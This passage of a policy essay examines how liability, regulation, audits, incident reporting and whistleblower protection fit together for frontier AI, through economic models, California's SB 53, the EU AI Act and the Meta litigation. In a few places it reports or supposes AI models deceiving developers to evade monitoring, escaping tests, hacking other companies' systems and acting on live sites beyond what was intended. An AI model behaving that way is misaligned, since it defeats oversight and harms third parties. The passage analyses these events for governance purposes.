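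With these numbers, using both liability and regulation is best as long as more than about 16% of firms are poor. AI companies range from start-ups to some of the richest companies in the world, so for ordinary harms Schmitz's argument supports using both. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer, every company counts as poor, and the argument supports regulation alone. Schmitz adds that if the government could set a different standard for each level of wealth, it would again have no reason to apply both policies to the same firm. It would regulate poor firms and leave rich ones to the courts, though many people would consider that unfair.

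*The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation. When money cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury, and people can reduce their own exposure to the danger, liability alone is inefficient. Adding regulation can allow courts to set a higher, more efficient standard of care. The best regulatory standard is again lower than the one courts apply.

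### Mixes that get in each other's way

In all these models, when using both is best, the regulator sets a fairly low minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes some firms to exceed it. A safe harbour for companies that meet the minimum would remove that threat. In the worked example, if firms that met the 0.414 standard could no longer be held liable, even the rich firms would do only what the standard required. The average cost would rise from 0.362 to 0.379, higher than under liability alone or the best standard alone. A government that wants to offer a safe harbour should therefore make the standard stricter.

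In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair address similar problems in environmental policy by dividing combinations of policies into those that always work well together, those that interfere with each other, and those whose effect depends on the context. They set out this approach earlier in *Regulatory pluralism* (1999). A legal minimum standard for pollution control works well with a voluntary programme for going further, because firms that ignore the programme still have to meet the minimum. But a rule that prescribes a particular technology works badly with a pollution tax, because the tax is meant to let each firm find its own cheapest way to pollute less.

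Gunningham and Sinclair classify liability, like taxes, as an economic instrument. By the same reasoning, a detailed rulebook for AI developers would take away one of the main benefits of liability, the freedom to invent better precautions. Schmitz's example shows that this loss is worth accepting when many firms are too poor for liability to influence them.

Gunningham and Sinclair also warn against "smorgasbordism", the mistake of using every helpful policy when fewer would do. They suggest holding some policies in reserve until others have failed. For example, the American nuclear industry's own safety body spent five years trying to get laggards to comply before it turned to the government regulator, which could close a plant. However, Gunningham and Sinclair would not escalate gradually where there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophe or irreversible loss, so their advice gives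 little support to holding back levers when regulating the most dangerous AI models.

### Detecting a violation and proving it

Nobody has reliable figures for how often audits, incident reports or whistleblower channels expose violations at AI companies, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

Suppose an audit and a hotline each catch 40% of serious violations, independently of each other. The audit misses 60% of violations and the hotline misses 60% of those, so 36% escape both and the two together catch 64%. Adding the hotline catches another 24% of all violations if the company already has audits, but 40% if it does not. The hotline adds less alongside audits because the two sometimes catch the same violation, which makes them substitutes.

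Levers that supply different things can be complements. To win a lawsuit, a plaintiff might need both evidence of what the company did and a clear standard to judge it by. If the chance of having each is 0.2, and the two are independent, the chance of having both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Raising one chance to 0.8 lifts the chance of having both to 0.16, and raising both to 0.8 lifts it to 0.64. So better evidence adds 0.12 when the chance of a clear standard is 0.2, and 0.48 when it is 0.8. A whistleblower who supplies documents and an auditing profession that develops clear standards could help each other in this way.

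The chance of detection and the size of the penalty also multiply. If a violation carries a $100 million fine and outsiders catch 40% of violations, a company can expect to pay $40 million per violation on average. If either the fine or the chance of detection is zero, it can expect to pay nothing.

Two levers can be complements in deterring violations even if they often catch the same ones. Suppose a company would save $50 million by skipping a precaution, and the fine is again $100 million. With only the audit or only the hotline, the expected fine is $40 million, so the company skips the precaution. With both, the expected fine is $64 million, so the company complies. If the precaution cost only $30 million, either lever would be enough, and adding the other would not change the company's decision. Whether the same two levers are complements or substitutes can therefore vary from company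 to company.

Two levers catch fewer violations together if both depend on the same evidence. Suppose the audit and the hotline still catch 40% of violations each, but both need company records, which are missing for 30% of violations. Each lever must then catch about 57% of the violations with records, since 0.57 × 0.7 is about 0.4. If the levers are independent among those violations, about 18% of them escape both. Together the levers therefore catch about 82% of violations with records, or 57% of all violations, compared with 64% if they were fully independent.

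Adding more levers that need the same records soon stops helping. A third raises the total to about 65%, and adding more can never raise it above 70%. The total would reach 74% if the third lever still caught 40% of violations but did not need the records, as with testimony from an engineer who saw what happened. This example assumes that records go missing at random, but if a company avoids writing down its worst decisions, the violations without records will be the most serious ones.

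### Effort moves to what outsiders can measure

Levers can change which safety work a company does as well as how much. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure some of an employee's tasks but not others. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way might work harder on the basic skills tested but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

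In the simplest version, the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all. If the employee does some of both, the best reward for a little more work on the measured task is

B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of that work, B₂ is the value of the same amount of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the employee gives up to do it. For example, if the measured work is worth $10, the unmeasured work is worth $8, and each hour on one takes half an hour from the other, the best reward is $6 an hour. If each hour took an hour and a half from the unmeasured work, the formula would give minus $2, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

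Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best contract sometimes contains no reward for performance. This happens when the unmeasured work is essential and the employee can move effort freely between tasks, because any bonus would then draw all the effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, so a fixed wage works better.

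For an AI company, the measured work might be running standard tests and filing reports on time, while the unmeasured work is looking for unknown dangers. If regulators, auditors, insurers and courts all look at the same test results, each additional lever gives the company another reason to put its best people on those tests, and the public could end up less safe even if every result is accurate. A lever that rewards different work, such as a channel for researchers who think the tests miss something, could offset this.

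The problem is smaller if the two kinds of work support each other. A team that builds software for the standard tests may find that it also makes new dangers easier to explore. In that case, k is negative and the reward should be larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give a separate team a fixed budget to look for unfamiliar risks.

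### How a weak AI safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule for one company can make another less careful. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

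In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each company spends the square of the amount of safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875. If the developer added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved.

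Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's final product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it had already reached. The developer can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to do all the safety work. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist barely breaks even.

A weaker rule can do more damage. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 also makes it worthwhile for the developer to stop investing, and safety falls to 0.38. A minimum of 0.37 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire.

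Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the developer must bring the product's safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then bring it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more from the start but couldn't trust it to do so, and the regulation makes that commitment credible.

The backfiring effect does not appear in a newer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, includes several competing specialists and uses a different formula for how spending improves safety, drawing on research into how AI models improve with more data. In this model, minimum standards for either the developer or the specialists increase investment in safety. Strict standards also reduce profits, which might slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to Laufer and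 colleagues' simpler assumptions. Backfiring is therefore possible but not inevitable, and regulators should check for it. Tsoy's model covers minor errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

### What the models leave out

The models' biggest omission is deception. In Schmitz's model, the regulator can see exactly how much care a firm takes, so safety measures could not be merely cosmetic and nobody would need auditors or whistleblowers. Kolstad and colleagues likewise assume that firms know the regulatory standard and that the government enforces it perfectly. The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker, so no employee can disagree with the managers and speak up.

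In Schmitz's model, one firm's choices do not affect another's risk, whereas AI developers may cut corners because they are racing each other. Schmitz also assumes that a firm's wealth is unrelated to the harm it could cause. In AI, the richest developers tend to build the most capable models. If those models are also the most dangerous, liability may work better than in the example for large harms that the developer could still pay for. Finally, Schmitz assumes that every firm will operate, which leaves out Weil's concern about whether to build a system at all.

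Most of these models also ignore the cost of running the system. In the worked example, adding liability to the best standard and then lowering the standard saves 0.013 per firm. If the lawsuits cost more than that per firm, the government should use regulation alone.

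## What AI laws connect and what they keep apart

Lawmakers can't assume, as most of the economists' models do, that a regulator can see how careful a firm is being. They have to decide what a company must hand over, who receives it and what the recipient may do with it. Those decisions determine whether one of the four measures can help another. For example, an incident report can prompt an audit only if it reaches someone who can order one. The text of a law can show that such a connection exists, but not that anyone uses it.

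Many governments have not yet set up the individual mechanisms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The main laws in force for frontier developers come from California and the European Union.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, following the approach Bommasani and colleagues had outlined. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its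 heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt from the ban on misleading statements.

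These penalties make whistleblowing more useful. California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, a limit that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) criticised in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* before SB 53 passed. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that because SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its framework, any California employee can now report a breach to the government with protection from retaliation. Employees' reports also help the Attorney General enforce the penalties, because the office has few other ways to learn that a company didn't follow its framework. On paper, then, binding frameworks and whistleblower protection are complements in the strict sense, since each is more useful when the other is in place.

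The protection is narrower for dangers that break no rule. SB 53 covers reports of these dangers only if they concern a catastrophic risk and come from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law does not protect an engineer on another team who reports the same danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments also removed contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

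The late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.01% of a year's sales. Because the penalty depends on what a company promises in its framework, the company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company.

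### What California learns about incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
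- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

LawAI, which analyses the European rules in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, has also proposed amendments to SB 53. It reads the bill's catastrophic-risk category as covering only events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. It also objects that a developer cannot confidently judge whether a deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

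Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a bank's computers and causes $200 million of damage, but injures nobody. Since the damage is also well below $1 billion, the company would have to report the event only if the agent had deceived its developer in the way the law describes, and the company itself judges whether it did. If a foreign government stole the weights of the company's best model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the company would not have to report the theft.

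The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. According to the Assembly committee, a late amendment limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. California officials later said that the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public heard about the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that the agents had attacked.

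When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, and amending the report if it learns more later is optional. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds the same weakness across state AI laws, which require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

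The Office may pass a report to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Attorney General has the same power, so a report can reach the only official who can bring a case under SB 53. But the statute exempts incident reports from public records requests, so an injured person cannot use one of these requests to get a report for a lawsuit. Other developers do not receive the reports, even if their models have the same flaw. From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the details.

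Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. LawAI objects that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. If one company spends months looking for ways its internal agents could escape and another runs a few quick tests, the first will probably have more bad news to report. An employee could expose a company that dropped tests promised in its framework, but would have no violation to report if the framework promised only a few quick tests and the company ran them.

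An outside auditor could tell the state that the tests were too easy, but SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That requirement would have taken effect after a delay, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to report how much those assessors were involved in evaluating each new model.

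SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm either. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts it on this point with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies. But the statute has no rule on whether breaking a published framework counts as negligence, so courts must decide.

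### Proposals to join the levers in California

LawAI's first priority is to require companies to report certain events whether or not anyone is harmed. These include theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model circumventing its developer's controls. A developer can observe these events without estimating how much they raise the risk of catastrophe. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

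Its other amendments would let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation. They would also extend reporting to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less computing power. Developers would have to report near misses and anything else they believed was material to public safety. Quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk would replace the summaries of internal assessments.

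The amendment that would do most to connect the levers would give the Office the power to investigate. The Office could compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts, and publish what it found. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. An incident report could then lead to something close to an audit, and the evidence would still exist if somebody sued. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and would require developers to plan fixes and show that they had made them.

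LawAI wrote its amendments in response to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18. Earlier that month he had signed two laws on outside checking. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither the verifiers nor the registry will be ready soon, because the order gives state officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 2027 to complete the first steps on the registry.

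The order also called for recommendations on whether to place verifiers in large developers' laboratories to check safety frameworks and risk assessments, require a tested "kill switch", and count loss-of-control events as reportable incidents. Together, these changes would give SB 53 the audits that legislators had removed. But the order only commissioned advice and did not change what developers must report.

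The recommendations, released on November 18, call for baseline standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State-written standards would prevent a company from lowering its obligations by publishing an undemanding framework.

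None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Wolffe (2026) reported on December 1, in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for them. The decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on independent verification and "full incident reporting".

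### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives both incident reports and tips from whistleblowers. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has not signed the Code and must show compliance another way.

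According to Kodama and Chen, the Code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures, and the company must keep its documentation for at least five years. An auditor or investigator could do much more with such a report than with the short statement California requires.

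It is hard to decide when the duty applies. The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that the drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but did not adapt the definition. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading, a developer might not have to report that its model had broken into another company's servers.

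The Commission tries to fix this in its guidelines by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Measure 9.3 of the Code likewise requires signatories to report such a breach if their model's involvement led to it "directly or indirectly". LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangerous models. But neither document binds the courts, and nobody has settled what makes a breach "serious". It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally and never puts on the EU market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but, according to LawAI, did not report at least one other incident, perhaps partly because the duty's scope is unclear.

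Under the Code, signatories should also have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. However, GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident or make companies routinely share the lessons with one another.

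Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office through an online tool. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblowing directive has protected them from retaliation if EU law governs their employment contracts. Most people who work on frontier models are in California, so they depend mainly on California law and on their employer's promise under the Code not to retaliate.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models also began in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One authority can therefore receive a report or a tip, examine the model and impose a penalty. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Separate product liability rules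 cover compensation for victims.

Article 78(5) also allows EU regulators to share information from incident reports with their American counterparts, who could then learn about incidents that California's law did not require anyone to report.

### New York and the federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and publish more detailed frameworks. The added detail gives employees and regulators more promises to check, but faster reporting helps less if nobody has to investigate afterwards. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

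The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide when they report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public, to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay, and the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent protected reports. The bill was still pending in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) supported it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but identified several gaps.

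One of those gaps is between whistleblowing and audits. Suppose a researcher at an outside testing organisation discovers that a developer published only the favourable results. The bill would probably not protect the researcher for reporting this, because they work for the testing organisation and not the developer. Gitau and colleagues point to a similar problem in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at publicly traded companies, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

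The bill is also poorly connected to state law. It covers violations of federal but not state law, so it would not protect an employee who reported that a company had broken SB 53, although California law might. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. For example, a company that held a meeting about the danger but changed nothing might argue that the employee was not protected.

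Three broader proposals in Congress focus on government evaluation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so it includes both inspection and liability, the pair analyzed in the economic models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

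The White House has relied on voluntary measures and public demands. A voluntary accord of September 2026 includes a commitment to outside auditors, but a company that breaks that commitment faces no automatic penalty. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty if a large developer wrote the commitment into its published framework and then failed to follow through.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

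A federal process could strengthen California's system or take reports away from it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law or guidance in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the federal standard would violate SB 53, so even voluntary guidance would become enforceable. But the federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state could lose the information its Attorney General would use to bring a case.

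| Law or proposal | Levers present | Links present | Links missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, state penalties | Employees can safely report a broken framework; incident reports and tips can reach the Attorney General | No required audit or investigation after an incident; reports do not reach other developers or victims |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, fines | Reports and tips go to the AI Office; the Commission can examine models and impose fines | No required independent investigation; unclear duties for cyberattacks and internal models |
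| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports, published frameworks | More detailed promises for outsiders to check | No specified investigation after a report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Whistleblower protection | Tips can reach regulators and Congress | Outside evaluators and reports of state-law violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Government evaluation | Evaluation backed by a power to block models | Binding federal safety standards |
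| MONITOR Act (bill) | Government evaluation | Release depends on approval | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluation, liability | Evaluators inside companies, backed by a power to block models | Not yet law |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside audits | Enforceable in California if a large developer adds the promise to its framework | A penalty of its own |

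## How leaked documents and audit standards enter lawsuits

Under SB 53, people injured by an AI system still have to sue under ordinary law, which already connects lawsuits to whistleblowing and audits. An insider's documents can help a plaintiff start a case and prove what managers knew. Published standards and audit reports can help a court decide how careful the company should have been. These connections long predate AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries, especially drugs and social media.

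### What an insider's documents do for a plaintiff

In American federal courts, plaintiffs must describe specific facts before they reach discovery, the stage when they can demand the defendant's files. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that these facts must make the claim plausible, and a judge can dismiss a complaint that falls short. The rule for fraud is stricter, because the plaintiff has to state who made the false statement, when, and what was false about it. These requirements are hard to meet if the company has kept the facts secret, because the plaintiff needs discovery to find them.

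A leaked document can give a plaintiff the facts needed to keep a lawsuit from being dismissed early. Suppose a company tells customers that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a business that relied on this claim suspects the company knew it was false. A complaint based only on suspicion would probably fail. But a former engineer might leak a memo, written three weeks before release, in which the safety team reported that anyone could get around the refusals. The business could then quote the memo in its complaint and name the managers who received it. If the judge let the case continue, the business could demand the test results behind the memo and question the managers under oath.

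State attorneys general can usually demand documents during an investigation, before they sue. A leak still helps them by showing which company to investigate and what to ask for.

Proof that managers knew of a danger can also raise the damages, because it helps to show the malice or recklessness needed for punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a teenager suffered severe burns when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before the company sold the car. The jury awarded the teenager about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award.

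Leaks and lawsuits reinforce each other in such cases. A damaging memo does much less harm to a company if nobody can sue over it, and the right to sue is of little use to someone who lacks the evidence to get past the first hearing.

Several obstacles can keep an insider's documents out of court or away from the public. Most employees sign confidentiality agreements, and many never come forward because they fear losing their jobs. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who give them to a newspaper. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice and the lawyer's replies. Judges can seal documents, which lets the two sides read them but not other victims, and a settlement may end the case before anyone presents them in open court.

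### Neurontin

In 1996, the microbiologist David Franklin took a job at Parke-Davis, a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert. Parke-Davis sold Neurontin, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only as an additional treatment for epileptic seizures. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but companies may not promote it for them. Franklin concluded that the company had hired him to promote Neurontin for unapproved uses, including pain and bipolar disorder. He left within months and sued that August.

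Franklin used the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. He argued that the promotion had caused false claims to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, because Medicaid did not cover many of these uses. Since this was a fraud case, Franklin had to meet the stricter pleading rule. In 2001, Judge Patti Saris ruled that he had described the promotion in enough detail, and the main claims went ahead.

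Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, settled in May 2004. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to two crimes, and the company paid $430 million in criminal and civil penalties. Franklin received about $24.6 million. The penalties came to roughly 16% of Neurontin's 2003 sales, which were about $2.7 billion.

The case also put thousands of pages of company documents on the public record, and the University of California, San Francisco, built an online archive for them. Michael Steinman and colleagues used them in a 2006 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* to describe how the company had promoted Neurontin through advisory boards, consultants' meetings and courses for doctors. In 2009, Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used files from later Neurontin lawsuits to compare 20 trials of unapproved uses with what had been published. Only 12 had been published, and in 8 of those the main outcome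 differed from the one in the original plan. Doctors could not have learned this from the medical journals alone. Researchers used files from lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx in similar ways.

In 2010, the health insurer Kaiser persuaded a Boston jury that Pfizer had fraudulently promoted Neurontin. To show how many prescriptions the fraud had caused, Kaiser relied partly on an economist's statistical analysis of promotional spending. The jury awarded $47 million, which the law automatically tripled to $142 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2013.

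Nobody knows whether Kaiser would have sued without Franklin, but Franklin's case produced a great deal of material for later plaintiffs and researchers. Almost fourteen years passed between Franklin's complaint and Kaiser's verdict.

### The Meta documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and *The Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles based on them. In some of the research, a minority of teenage girls reported that Instagram had harmed their mental health. Haugen's lawyers also sent documents to attorneys general in California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to giga.law's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials* (2021). A month later, a coalition that included several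 of those states began investigating Instagram, as The Day's *Coalition of state attorneys general opens investigation of Instagram's impact on children* reported.

Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. Platformer's *The states sue Meta over child safety* describes Haugen's documents as a large part of the reason for the investigation. The Massachusetts attorney general confirmed that the state's case would rely substantially on what Haugen had released, according to News From The States. Meta treated much of the evidence as confidential, so the states blacked out many paragraphs of their 233-page federal complaint until Meta agreed to release them, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023).

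Discovery then produced documents written after Haugen left. In a separate suit by the District of Columbia, Meta handed over four documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in which its researchers discussed what its lawyers had told them. Meta later tried to take the documents back because they contained legal advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, describes Meta's lawyers advising researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. It also describes the lawyers trying to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.

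Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold the documents. Privilege does not protect legal advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that the advice had done so, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

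Other courts may not follow Williams. A federal judge in California refused to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026). The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place in July 2026, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked the court to reverse the order. Its brief cites an article of advice for company lawyers, "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". If companies follow such advice, whistleblowers and plaintiffs will find less evidence in company documents.

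By late 2026, Meta had lost several trials and settled other cases:

| Case | How it ended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman's suit, Los Angeles (March 2026) | Jury verdict | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million |
| New Mexico, child safety (March and August 2026) | Jury verdict, then judge's order | Meta owes $942 million and must change its products; it plans to appeal |
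| Nearly all other states (August 2026) | Settlement during trials in California and Tennessee | Meta will pay up to $18 billion and change its products |
| First school district chosen for trial | Settlement before trial | All the companies settled |
| Two teenagers, Los Angeles (October 2026) | Settlements around the start of trial | Meta left the case, which continued against Snap |
| New Mexico, privacy (September and October 2026) | Jury verdict, then judge's order | Judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion; it plans to appeal |

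Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports most of these results. Internal documents mattered in at least some of the trials. In the New Mexico child-safety case, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that employees had learned of the harm from Meta's own research programme but the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*).

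Haugen's leak prompted an investigation, the investigation led to the states' lawsuits, and one of those lawsuits uncovered evidence that she could not have taken with her. The leak was not solely responsible for every result. New Mexico's investigators had also posed as children online, and the $25 billion privacy penalty concerned a different scandal.

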